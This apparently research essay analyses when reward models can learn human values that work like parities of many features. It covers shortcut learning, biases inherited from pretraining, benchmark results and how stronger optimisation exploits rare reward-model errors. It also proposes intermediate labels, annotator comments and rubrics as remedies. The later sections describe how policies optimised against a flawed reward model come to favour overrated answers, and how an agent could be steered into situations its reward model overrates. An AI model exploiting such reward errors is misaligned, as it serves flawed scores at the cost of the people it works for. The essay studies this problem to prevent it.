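The exponential shrinks quickly as $Q$ grows, while $K$ only multiplies the total, so $Q$ needs to grow only as the logarithm of $K$. The bound falls to 5% at about 880 examples per cluster for ten values, and at about 1,110 for a thousand values.

The theorem assumes that pretraining has already produced nearly all the structure needed to learn the values. The directions for different values must be at right angles, new examples must come from the same distribution as the training data, and only the final layer learns. The clusters must also be extremely tight. With 880 examples per cluster and 4,096 activations, a typical example must lie within 0.07 of its cluster's centre, while the two centres for each value are 2 apart. The guarantee is also only probabilistic, and for ten values its probability formula is uninformative until $Q$ reaches about 160,000. The slow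 growth with $K$ is therefore more informative than the figure of 880.

Im and Li checked some of these assumptions on Llama-3.1-8B, using statements that express personas such as being risk-averse. After they subtracted a component common to all the statements, the activations for different personas were nearly at right angles. But each persona was a single named trait, which is the kind of value most likely to have a direction. A value that depended on whether two traits matched would have approval at two opposite corners of a square and disapproval at the other two, so no single direction would separate them.

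People may also judge answers by the same features but weight them differently. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, trained a reward model on this assumption. They created artificial raters who each liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. Given ten comparisons from a new rater, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices. The researchers built the raters' preferences as weighted sums, so we can't conclude from this result whether real people's preferences also take that form.

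It does illustrate how pooling data can hide a feature. When Barreto and colleagues trained the features without telling the model which rater had made each choice, adapting the final layer to a new rater gave no improvement. If half of the raters like long answers and half dislike them, the choice is an exclusive-or of the rater's taste and the answer's length, so length has no main effect in the pooled data. A model trained on that data has no reason to keep track of length, even if pretraining supplied it as a feature. (Ten comparisons are also very few for fitting about 2,000 weights, so the information may still have been there.)

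### The elephant objection

Finding a direction for goodness doesn't show that goodness is simple, just as one number wouldn't explain elephants to an alien. This objection is right about description length, and the commenter who had pointed to emergent misalignment accepted it, replying that the model's concept of goodness presumably lies in the weights that the direction activates. In an 8-billion-parameter model stored at eight bits per parameter, that concept can be at most 64 billion bits long. If it took up even 0.001% of the weights, it would be 640,000 bits long. Each choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so 100,000 comparisons couldn't convey such a concept to a learner that didn't already have it.

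But the comparisons don't have to convey the whole description, which is as long as before, because the model acquired most of it in pretraining. Choosing one feature out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits, and 100,000 comparisons can easily supply even an accurate weighting of a few thousand activations. A value can therefore be complex in Yudkowsky's sense and still be easy for a reward model to learn. This depends on the model's concept matching the one the annotators have in mind. If the model's concept of goodness puts too little weight on honesty, for example, the comparisons have to correct it.

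### What the base model leaves behind

Pretraining also affects what a reward model values when the comparisons don't determine this. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Some of the models were built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

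More generally, reward models based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The choice of base model explained 27% of the variance in how differently the reward models ranked words. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the original language models assigned to these words before any preference training.

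They then trained their own reward models from both bases with identical data and settings. On 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Qwen, which they tried as a third base, still differed from the other two even after 100,000. Another developer's pair of models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, although that training method deliberately preserved parts of the original model.

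One-word answers to unusual questions are a narrow test, and few annotators would have compared "love" with "freedom" directly. The bias may last because comparisons of ordinary answers provide little evidence about which of the two matters more, so training leaves the starting preference mostly in place. The same might happen with a hard exception to a rule. If the comparisons give almost no signal about it, the reward model's scores will depend on the associations the language model already had with such cases.

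### Are combinations of features available too?

If language models also had a direction for every combination of their features, a parity would be as easy to learn as a single feature. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, claimed that when a model represents two features as directions, it also represents their exclusive-or, which is their parity, even if it has no obvious use for it. Marks thought the claim was absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but the results, reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), supported Shah.

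Marks was surprised because exclusive-or doesn't come automatically. If two features $a$ and $b$ are each coded as 0 or 1, their four combinations are the corners of a square. A straight line can separate the corner where both features are present from the other three, so a weighted sum with a threshold can compute "and". The same is true of "or", where the line separates the corner with neither feature. Exclusive-or requires separating one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, which no straight line can do, so the model needs additional computation.

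A single neuron can provide it by accident. Suppose a neuron adds the two features but can't output more than 1, so its output is $h=\min(1,a+b)$. Then

$$a \oplus b = 2h - a - b,$$

where $\oplus$ stands for exclusive-or. A weighted sum can now read the exclusive-or, although the model may have had a quite different use for the neuron. One comment on Marks's post explains the results in this way. When a model packs many computations into few neurons, the output for one feature comes to depend slightly on whether another is present.

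Training can disfavour such a by-product even when it is available to a reward model. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a small artificial network where weighted sums can recover either a single feature or an exclusive-or. The exclusive-or requires much larger weights. Based on the weights in the paper, their sum of squares is about 5.8 times as large, and standard regularisation penalises that sum. Accidental features may also cause little variation in the activations. If an exclusive-or causes a tenth as much variation as a single feature does, gradient descent on the final layer needs about 100 times as many steps to give it the same influence on the score.

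Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to read features from a model's activations. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that a probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't represent the feature, for example because the probe has memorised its training examples. It doesn't matter for a reward model whether the original language model ever used the exclusive-or, because the final layer only needs to read it. But the reward model has to judge new cases, and a probe that had memorised its examples wouldn't show that the final layer can read the exclusive-or in those.

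Any model can also hold only a limited number of combinations. The counting argument for queries extends from one function to weighted sums of $d$ activations. On uniform inputs, the squared correlations between the parities and their best weighted sums add up to at most $d$, rather than the limit of 1 for a single function. This limits the average squared correlation, as shown below for $d = 4{,}096$.

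| Combinations | Number of parities | Largest possible average squared correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs out of 100 features | 4,950 | 0.83 |
| Triples out of 100 features | 161,700 | 0.025 |
| Pairs out of 10,000 features | 50 million | 0.00008 |
| Ten-way combinations of 100 features | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A model of this size has room for about 90 balanced features and all their pairs, but nothing else. So if features are balanced and independent, Shah's claim can hold for the features that researchers test, but not for every pair of features in a language model. Most features are rare, which makes their exclusive-or easier to read. If two independent features are each present in 1% of texts, their exclusive-or differs from "or" only in the 0.01% of texts that contain both, and "or" is easy to read.

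The discussion of Marks's post includes a similar counting argument, that the number of combinations of any size grows exponentially with the number of features. A model can still have directions for some large combinations if learning them helps it predict text, but it can't have one for every large combination that a developer's goal might depend on.

### What text is least likely to supply

Pretraining is most likely to give a model concepts that people name, discuss and react to in writing, such as betrayal. A hospital's unpublished rule about which five circumstances allow staff to release a patient's records meets none of these conditions, so a model might understand each circumstance and still have no feature for the combination.

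Rarity makes this worse. Suppose a distinction affects one word in a billion. A training set of ten trillion words contains 10,000 relevant examples, which is plenty for learning a distinction with a noticeable main effect. But learning a balanced parity of five features out of 100 is conjectured to take about 100 million gradient steps. If the model sees each example once, at most 10,000 of its gradient steps include a relevant example, so it would probably not learn the parity unless other passages explained how to compute it step by step.

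Text also gives little help with distinctions that people draw without explaining them. If a thousand reviewers call some jokes cruel and others affectionate but never say why, a language model gets only their verdicts, as it would in preference training. It may still learn the distinction if simpler features of the jokes predict those verdicts. If they don't, adding more text of the same kind helps no more than adding more comparisons.

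Personal preferences are another gap, since most people haven't written down what they would choose in most situations. A language model can supply the features that a person's preference depends on, but the person still has to show how those features combine. The same applies to a policy for AI agents that a company wrote after the model's training data ended. The model probably has features for "the user gave permission" and "the action is reversible", and if each of these always counts in the same direction under the policy, a few hundred comparisons could be enough to teach it. If the policy depends on whether the permission matches the account, the system and the type of action, the reward model may have to learn that match from the comparisons alone.

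## What does a reward model learn when a shortcut is easier than the goal?

When a reward model can't find a match like that, gradient descent fits whichever easy feature agrees with the labels, and the loss falls much as it would if the model were learning the policy. Suppose a company lets an agent change an account only if the user's permission covers that account. Suppose also that the agents that followed this rule in the training data nearly always posted a confirmation message. The message is a shortcut, an easy feature that agrees with the goal on the training data but isn't part of the goal.

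If human values contain something like a large parity, a reward model will probably learn shortcuts instead. This can happen even when the values are easy to learn, because a shortcut can be easier.

### An exclusive-or with a shortcut

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes the smallest case. Every example is correctly labeled with the exclusive-or of two of its $d$ features, and a third feature, the shortcut, agrees with the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. With two accounts, the exclusive-or would be whether the permission and the action concern the same account, and the shortcut would be the confirmation message. The network has one hidden layer and trains on fresh batches with the same logistic loss as a Bradley–Terry reward model.

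Margalit Glasgow proved in 2024 that this kind of network can learn the exclusive-or without the shortcut from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than $d$. When the shortcut is present, training goes through three phases.

1. Each neuron has an input weight on the shortcut and an output weight, and their signs are random at the start. Within a few steps the signs agree, so every neuron pushes the prediction towards the shortcut.
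2. The shortcut weights grow exponentially. The weights for the exclusive-or can grow at a similar rate, but the push that starts them off is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, which is 100 for 10,000 features. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions on typical inputs simply match the shortcut.
3. For the rest of training, which is most of it, the network is confident wherever the shortcut is right, so those examples add almost nothing to the gradient. The shortcut weights still creep upwards, while the growth of the exclusive-or weights becomes exponentially small.

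LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, as the number of features grows, accuracy tends to 1 on inputs where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0 where it disagrees, which is worse than random guessing. This holds after training on about as many examples as it would take to learn the exclusive-or alone.

The theorem requires $\lambda$ to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so counterexamples to the shortcut must become vanishingly rare as $d$ grows. It also covers only a limited amount of training, so it doesn't rule out the network learning the exclusive-or later.

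The counterexamples matter so much because the Bradley–Terry gradient depends on $y-\psi$, the label minus the model's current prediction. When the model has fitted the shortcut $s$ as well as possible, $\psi = (1-2\lambda)s$, and the average product of the true goal with what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-\psi)\,y] = 1-(1-2\lambda)^2 = 4\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

A shortcut that fails 10% of the time therefore leaves about a third of the original signal, and one that fails 1% of the time leaves about a twenty-fifth. For a simplified model of a single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar also give a formula for when the exclusive-or overtakes the shortcut. The last column below applies this formula with a learning rate of 0.05 and a starting weight of 0.001 on the exclusive-or.

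| How often the shortcut fails | Signal left for the goal | Steps until the goal overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | about 370 |
| 1% | 0.04 | about 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | about 11,400 |

LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations of whole networks, with 100 features, agree with the general picture. When the shortcut failed often enough, several neurons learned the exclusive-or around step 500. Other neurons kept the shortcut, so the trained network contained both. They call this evidence preliminary and haven't proved the result for a full network.

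A shortcut doesn't help the learner find the goal the way the first step of a staircase helps it find the later steps. The confirmation message isn't part of the rule about accounts, so finding it brings the learner no closer to that rule.

An exclusive-or of two features among 100 is easy for a network to learn. If the goal were a ten-way parity instead, many counterexamples to the shortcut wouldn't help much, because the network couldn't find the parity even without a shortcut. It would learn how reliable the shortcut is and then stop improving.

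Some methods for removing shortcuts use the order in which networks learn. *Just Train Twice*, for example, stops training early and then trains again with more weight on the examples that the first model got wrong. In preference data, most of those examples would be mislabeled. If the shortcut fails on 1% of comparisons and a random 20% of labels are wrong, only about 4% of the first model's apparent mistakes are real counterexamples to the shortcut.

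### When the value is easy too

A patient might always choose doctors who take time to explain the treatment, all of whom happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that has watched these choices could recommend either good explainers or family doctors, and either feature would be easy to learn.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models infer a user's values or superficial preferences when both explain the user's choices. It pairs 11 values from ethics and psychology, such as justice, not harming others, and tradition, with superficial preferences, such as formal or informal language. In the examples, a user might always choose an option that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The test question then swaps the styles, so the model has to predict whether the user would follow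 the value or the style.

Nine models chose the option with the user's preferred value 30% of the time on average, with individual rates from 23% to 40%. Guessing would give 50%. Showing a model 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Explicitly telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the average to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning kept mentioning the superficial features. The rate also depended on the value, and for tradition it was 51%.

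The models could recognise the values. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which value each option expressed, the models matched options to values accurately. But they were bad at inferring that the value was the reason for a series of choices.

This result has limited bearing on statistical query dimension. Each value is a single feature that predicts every choice in the examples, so a learner that used averages would find it immediately. The benchmark shows a preference for one easy feature over another, and the result would be the same if human values contained no parities. It also tests only what models infer from examples in a prompt, whereas preference training changes their weights. The models date from April 2025 or earlier.

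The examples also fit both answers equally well, which Ashkinaze and colleagues describe as a worst case, so a model that predicts "formal language" hasn't misjudged the evidence. The human participants who checked the materials knew beforehand which value the user preferred, so their 91% success rate doesn't measure how well people would do on the models' task.

Real preference data would usually contain some comparisons where value and style disagree. If they disagree in 1% of 10,000 comparisons, and 80% of labels are correct, then about 80 of those 100 labels match the value and 20 match the style. That is plenty of evidence for choosing between two known features. A reward model can therefore learn a value that is easy to learn from ordinary data, even when a shortcut is easier, provided that the data include such cases and training continues long enough to use them.

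### Shortcuts in a trained reward model

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in a real reward model. They compared a small open model from the OpenAssistant project before and after training on the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 Turbo marked each dialogue for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended goals, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then estimated how many points each feature added to the reward model's score, holding the other features and the prompt constant.

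Before training on HH-RLHF, a harmless answer scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher, on a scale that runs from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. So training taught the model the intended goal and weakened the probable shortcut without removing it, much as the simulated networks kept both features. (Eloquence may not be purely a shortcut, since people could reasonably prefer a well-written answer.)

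A language model also reworded 1% of the dialogues in a different tone while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Among the features the researchers tracked, only tone had a statistically significant effect, and it was small. The odds of a new error rose by 12 or 13% when the preferred answer became less positive or the rejected one more positive.

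In 26% of comparisons, the trained model gave the higher score to the answer that people had rejected. Many of the human labels in these comparisons are doubtful, though. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in only 34% of the comparisons where the model disagreed with it both before and after training, compared with 86% of those where the model agreed with it both times. This doesn't prove that the people were wrong, because two language models may make the same mistake.

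SEAL's regression models the score as a weighted sum of single features, so it can detect features that add to the score by themselves but not interactions between features. A balanced parity would therefore show no effect on the score, whether or not the reward model had learned it.

### Tests of subtle distinctions

Benchmarks can test more directly whether a reward model notices small differences that matter. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two answers about Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. The second is identical except that it replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it wrong. A reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, so under the Bradley–Terry model it had almost no preference between them. It scored a longer version of the wrong answer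 higher than both, at 4.66.

Their benchmark contains 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. Every right and wrong answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. A comparison is easy when the right answer has the more elaborate style and hard when the wrong one does. A model that judged only by style would score 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones, like LaBonte and Muthukumar's network. The leading reward model in 2024 scored 46.6% on the hard comparisons, so it also used content, but not enough to overcome style. It averaged 70.1% over all comparisons.

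Researchers still use this design. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses the easy and hard comparisons to test a method for removing style bias from reward models. The premise is that a model that scores content should do well on both. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), the older benchmark RewardBench is less useful now because scores on it are close to the maximum.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder replacement in which a model has to pick the one right answer out of four. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses it as one of four benchmarks. In the original June 2025 results, the best model averaged 84.1%, but its scores varied a lot by type of question.

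| What the model has to judge | Score of the best model overall |
|---|---|
| Whether the answer addresses the question | 98.4% |
| Safety | 96.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 84.6% |
| Several equally good answers | 81.2% |
| Mathematics | 77.6% |
| Precise instructions | 66.3% |

The last row covers requests such as answering without the letter u. Most of the other leading models scored between 35 and 55% on these, where guessing would give 25%. A program checked whether each answer obeyed the instruction, so bad labels probably don't explain the low scores.

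Scores on this benchmark run about 20 points below those on the original RewardBench, but part of the drop comes from requiring a model to beat three wrong answers instead of one. A model that wins 90% of independent pairwise comparisons would beat all three only 73% of the time. Mistakes in the benchmark account for some of the remaining errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a case where the answer marked correct refuses, on copyright grounds, to write a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*, while the answer marked wrong is harmless fan fiction.

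None of these failures looks like a parity. An answer avoids the letter u only if none of its words contains it, so each offending word counts against the answer. The failures more likely occurred because few training comparisons depended on such an instruction, while general quality and style affected nearly all of them. The benchmarks show that reward models miss distinctions people find obvious, but a low score could come from too few relevant training examples, a shortcut or computational hardness.

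### Why rare errors matter under optimisation

Training gives rare errors little weight. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no set of scores can reproduce people's preferences exactly, fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives the closest fit, weighted by how often each pair of answers is compared. Apart from a constant, the loss is the divergence between the true and predicted probabilities of a choice, averaged over comparisons.

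Suppose people choose the better answer 80% of the time. A model that gets 1% of comparisons backwards, predicting 20% where the truth is 80%, adds 0.0083 to its average loss. A model that ranks every pair correctly but always predicts 74% adds 0.0099. So correcting slight underconfidence on every comparison lowers the loss more than correcting the 1% that are backwards.

Developers then use the scores to choose or train for the best answers, and this can make rare errors common. Take a reward model that is wrong about 0.5% of answers, like one that has learned only the default in the earlier example with 99% ordinary situations. If the errors are independent, the chance that it misjudges at least one of 200 answers is

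$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 63\%.$$

An underrated answer does little harm because another good one usually takes its place, but an overrated answer tends to be chosen. Suppose the quality of answers follows a bell curve and scores are accurate, except that 0.5% of answers get an undeserved bonus of three standard deviations. The top-scoring answer is then overrated 8% of the time when there are 20 to choose from, 44% with 200, and 94% with 2,000. When the top-scoring answer out of 200 is overrated, it is on average only about 0.7 standard deviations better than a typical answer, while the best of 200 accurately scored answers is about 2.7 better.

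Real errors aren't independent. If the reward model fails only on requests about other people's medical records, then 200 answers to a cooking question contain none of these errors, while 200 answers to a request for records may contain dozens. Optimisation would therefore do no harm on most prompts but a lot of harm on a few.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. They treat answers as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that the average gain from optimisation is at most

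$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and $K$ measures how far optimisation moves the model away from its original behaviour. Beyond a certain $K$, further optimisation can't produce a larger gain and risks exploiting errors. This limit rises very slowly with more data. If $p$ is 1%, increasing $M$ from 10,000 to a million raises the limit by about 37%.

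They tested the law by training smaller models on up to 300,000 choices made by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which stood in for human judges. The predicted pattern explained 97 to 99% of the variation. But the larger model was itself trained on preferences, so if reward models trained this way can't learn some part of human values, the experiment leaves that part out.

A higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee a better result after optimisation either. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench led to worse results after training. RewardBench 2 scores are much better at predicting results when the reward model is used to pick the best of several answers. But Malik and colleagues found that training results could be significantly worse if the reward model and the model being trained came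 from different families, whatever the benchmark score.

### Biased feedback and hard targets

A reward model can also be wrong in a small region because the feedback there is poor. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, gives a lower bound for this problem. A fraction $\alpha$ of situations form a difficult region, and two possible worlds differ only in which actions are best there. In the region, labels lean one way or the other by a small amount $\varepsilon$, so that an action wins a comparison with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in one world and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ in the other. Let $\gamma$ be the value lost by acting as if in the wrong world. After $n$ comparisons, any learner's expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

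$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\operatorname{artanh}(2\varepsilon) \approx 8\varepsilon^2.$$

The exponent comes from adding up the information that comparisons provide about which world is the real one. Each comparison falls in the region with probability at most $\alpha$, and if it does, it provides about $8\varepsilon^2$ units of information.

The bound shrinks as $n$ grows, although the paper calls this an impossibility result. With a region of 1% and a lean of 0.1, the bound falls to 1% of $\gamma$ after about 4,000 comparisons. The number of comparisons needed is on the order of $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$, which can be large but isn't exponential. If something flags the situations in the region, annotators can skip the rest. By Gaikwad's formula, they then need only about 230 labels for the same accuracy, but finding that many flagged situations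 takes about 23,000 draws.

Gaikwad defines "biased" relative to the truly better action, so that labels favour that action in one world and disfavour it in the other. But the better action also changes between the worlds. If it is A in the first and B in the second, labels favour A with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in both, and no number of comparisons can tell the worlds apart. The bound makes sense only if labels favour the better action in each world, in which case the feedback is weak rather than misleading.

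Weak and misleading feedback both differ from a hard target. A parity over many features is a hard target because correct labels contain the answer, but a learner can't find it from averages. When labels are misleading, the right answer isn't in the data, even if the goal depends on a single feature.

| Problem | Do the labels identify the goal? | What more labels of the same kind do |
|---|---|---|
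| A shortcut that always agrees with the goal | No | Nothing |
| A shortcut that sometimes fails | Yes | Help, slowly if failures are rare |
| Weak feedback in a small region | Yes | Help, on the order of $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons |
| Misleading feedback in a region | No | Make the model more confident in the wrong answer |
| A large parity with correct labels | Yes | Help little, because the search is too long |

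A developer who sees only that a reward model does badly on certain requests might not be able to tell these problems apart. Carefully relabelling those requests would expose misleading feedback, but it wouldn't help with a parity, which would need richer feedback than a choice between two answers.

Gaikwad also shows how optimisation can enlarge a region where the reward model is wrong. Suppose optimisation multiplies the frequency of each situation by $e^{\beta s}$, where $s$ is its score and $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation. The region's share grows whenever scores inside it are higher on average than scores outside. If the region starts at 1% and every score there is two points higher than elsewhere, its share is 7% at $\beta = 1$ and 36% at $\beta = 2$. Gaikwad specifies simulations of this effect but doesn't report results. A chatbot doesn't choose its users' questions, so the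 calculation applies better to kinds of answer than to kinds of situation. An agent that acts over many steps partly determines which situations it meets, and training could lead it into those its reward model overrates.

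## What kinds of feedback would make a hard distinction learnable?

The lower bounds for statistical queries assume that a learner gets only inputs and final labels. A choice between two answers fits that description, but people can also label the steps that lead to a verdict, which can turn a hard parity into a series of easy problems.

Suppose the verdict is the parity of ten features out of 100, and annotators report each step in computing it. They give the exclusive-or of the first two relevant features, then the exclusive-or of that result and the third feature, and so on up to the ninth exclusive-or, which is the verdict. A learner can find the first pair by testing 4,950 candidates. Each later step combines the previous result with one new feature, which leaves at most 98 candidates. The table shows how the search shrinks as annotators add labels, for a learner that knows the order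 of the labels and tests candidates one at a time.

| Extra labels on each example | New features per label | Candidates to test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
| One, halfway | 5 | 133 million |
| Four, evenly spaced | 2 | about 23,000 |
| Eight | 1, after the first pair | about 5,700 |

A single label in the right place makes the search about 130,000 times shorter.

### Proofs for neural networks

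*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) gave the first proof that a neural network can learn this way. The network reads and writes a sequence one item at a time, and the target is a parity of half of its inputs. The number of gradient updates is polynomial in the number of inputs if the training sequences include the intermediate results, and exponential if they don't. During training the network receives the correct earlier steps, but afterwards it relies on its own. The final error is at most the sum of the errors on the steps, so nine steps with a 1% error rate each give a final error rate of at most 9%.

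The proof extends to any efficiently computable function, as do the later results of Danhofer and colleagues and of Daniely. It uses a label for every gate of a circuit that computes the function. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small fixed number of intermediate labels would give a similar advantage. For very long parities, one label at the halfway point wouldn't be enough, because each half would still be exponentially hard to learn.

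They also trained Transformers the size of the language model BERT-base. With 32 inputs, 16 of them relevant, a Transformer learned nothing from final labels in over two million steps, but learned the parity easily with intermediate labels.

Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that a one-layer Transformer can learn a parity in a single gradient update if it is given the correct intermediate steps. The number of examples has to grow slightly faster than the square of the number of features. This speed depends partly on the network's design. A built-in function turns the average of two features into their exclusive-or, so training only has to find which two positions to combine at each step.

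In Kim and Suzuki's experiments on parities with 32 relevant features out of 64, a model trained only on final labels never did better than chance. A model that received the correct earlier steps during training solved the problem. Another model had labels for every step but worked from its own earlier answers during training. It got better at the steps, but its final answers stayed at chance, because one unsolved step makes the result of a parity no better than a guess. Kim and Suzuki fixed this with a filter that switched off later steps until the model had learned the earlier ones.

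Seeing the steps can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) studies processes that repeatedly apply one unknown rule. The number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of steps if the learner sees only final answers, but doesn't depend on the number of steps if the training examples show every step. The theorem doesn't cover computing time, which is the main obstacle to learning parities.

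### When people supply only some of the steps

Including the steps in the training data isn't always enough for a model to learn them. In the running-parity experiment from *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, the solutions used for fine-tuning contained every step, but each step was a three-way parity of the previous result, a new input bit and a bit that the model chose freely. The 1,024 examples were too few for the model to learn this parity, so it produced almost no complete solutions for ordinary reinforcement learning to reward.

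Revealing most of each solution helped because a random guess at the last step was right about half the time. The model could also try both values of its free bit and find that the correct parity changed with it. That reduced the step to a two-way parity, which takes far fewer examples to learn. Another method, which cut solutions at fixed points and mixed the pieces, reached only 80% of the maximum reward after more than 16,000 iterations, while gradually shortening the hints had succeeded in under 700. So the order in which the model sees the steps can matter too.

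Annotators wouldn't have to explain every judgement. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained Transformers on parities of 50 features. A quarter of the examples spelled out all the steps, and the rest gave only the answer. After about ten million examples, the model's most likely response was an immediate guess. But when the researchers sampled its responses, about a quarter contained steps, and those responses were correct. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers made such responses more common, and accuracy quickly rose to 100%. This also worked when 10% of examples showed the steps. At 5%, the method was unreliable unless the first stage of training lasted longer.

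Tsilivis and colleagues also tested imperfect explanations. In one experiment, 10% of examples showed every step and 35% skipped every other step, and the model learned the parity without reinforcement learning. In another, each written step had up to a 10% chance of being wrong, and later steps built on the mistake. At a 10% error rate, the final answer to a ten-step chain would be right only about 55% of the time. Reinforcement learning still produced accurate models under some settings. Each step followed correctly from the previous one nine times in ten, so the rule for a single step remained learnable. Unlike human preference labels, the rewards in this experiment were accurate.

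### Comments from annotators

Even brief comments could help a great deal. Suppose a hospital's rule for releasing records is a parity of five circumstances out of 100. A learner that sees only verdicts has about 75 million candidate rules to consider. Now suppose each annotator also names one circumstance as decisive. Half of the comments name one of the five real circumstances, the other half name an irrelevant one, and the choice within each group is random. After 1,000 comments, each real circumstance has about 100 mentions and each irrelevant one has about five.

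The five circumstances can occur in only 32 combinations. If 20% of verdicts are wrong, twenty verdicts on each combination, or 640 in all, would almost certainly show what the rule requires for nearly every combination. The annotators don't need to know that the rule is a parity, as long as their comments mention the right facts often enough.

Scores on separate criteria help in the same way if each criterion covers part of the combination. An annotator might record separately whether the user gave permission, which account the permission covers and which account the agent changed. The reward model then has a label for each part. With only a single score for "respects the user's wishes", it would have to learn the whole combination from that score.

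### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of written criteria for judging an answer. *OpenRubrics* (2025) describes a common design in which one language model writes a rubric for the prompt and another uses it to compare two answers. A criterion can state an interaction, for example "the permission covers the account that the agent changed". A language model that can interpret this sentence can check the criterion without having to learn the interaction from preference data.

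*RubricBench* (2026) tests this with comparisons in which superficial qualities often favour the wrong answer. Accuracy was about 26 points higher when the judging models used human-written rubrics than when they used their own, and the gap was similar for small and large models. The paper concludes that the models can apply good criteria but often fail to choose them.

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li et al., 2026) uses the same benchmark to compare rubrics with ordinary scalar reward models, which give each response a single score. The table shows accuracy on all comparisons and on safety comparisons, where the right answer may depend on an exception, such as when to refuse a request. Guessing would give 50%.

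| Judge | All | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar reward model | 61.0% | 77.5% |
| RM-R1, which reasons before choosing | 46.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B without a rubric | 55.2% | 60.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B with its own rubrics | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B with learned rubrics | 82.8% | 83.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B with human rubrics | 83.1% | 92.5% |

On safety, the scalar model did much better than the model that reasoned first, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse with its own rubrics than with none, so writing down criteria can hurt if they omit the exception. Human rubrics gave the best results, which Sun and colleagues attribute to rare distinctions such as refusal boundaries and safety caveats. Nearly all the safety scores are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests there were only about 80 comparisons. If so, human rubrics led learned ones by seven comparisons. People also wrote their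 rubrics separately for each prompt, so we can't judge from these results how well a single written policy would work.

To produce the learned rubrics, a language model looked at pairs of answers from ordinary preference data and proposed criteria that would distinguish the preferred answer from the other. The system then compares answers $a$ and $b$ to prompt $x$ with a weighted sum,

$$F(x,a,b)=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i(x,a,b),$$

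where $z_i$ measures how strongly criterion $i$ favours $a$ over $b$, $w_i$ is the criterion's general importance, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its relevance to this prompt. The weights can't be negative, so the sum can't reverse a criterion. Any interaction between features of the answers has to be part of a criterion's wording.

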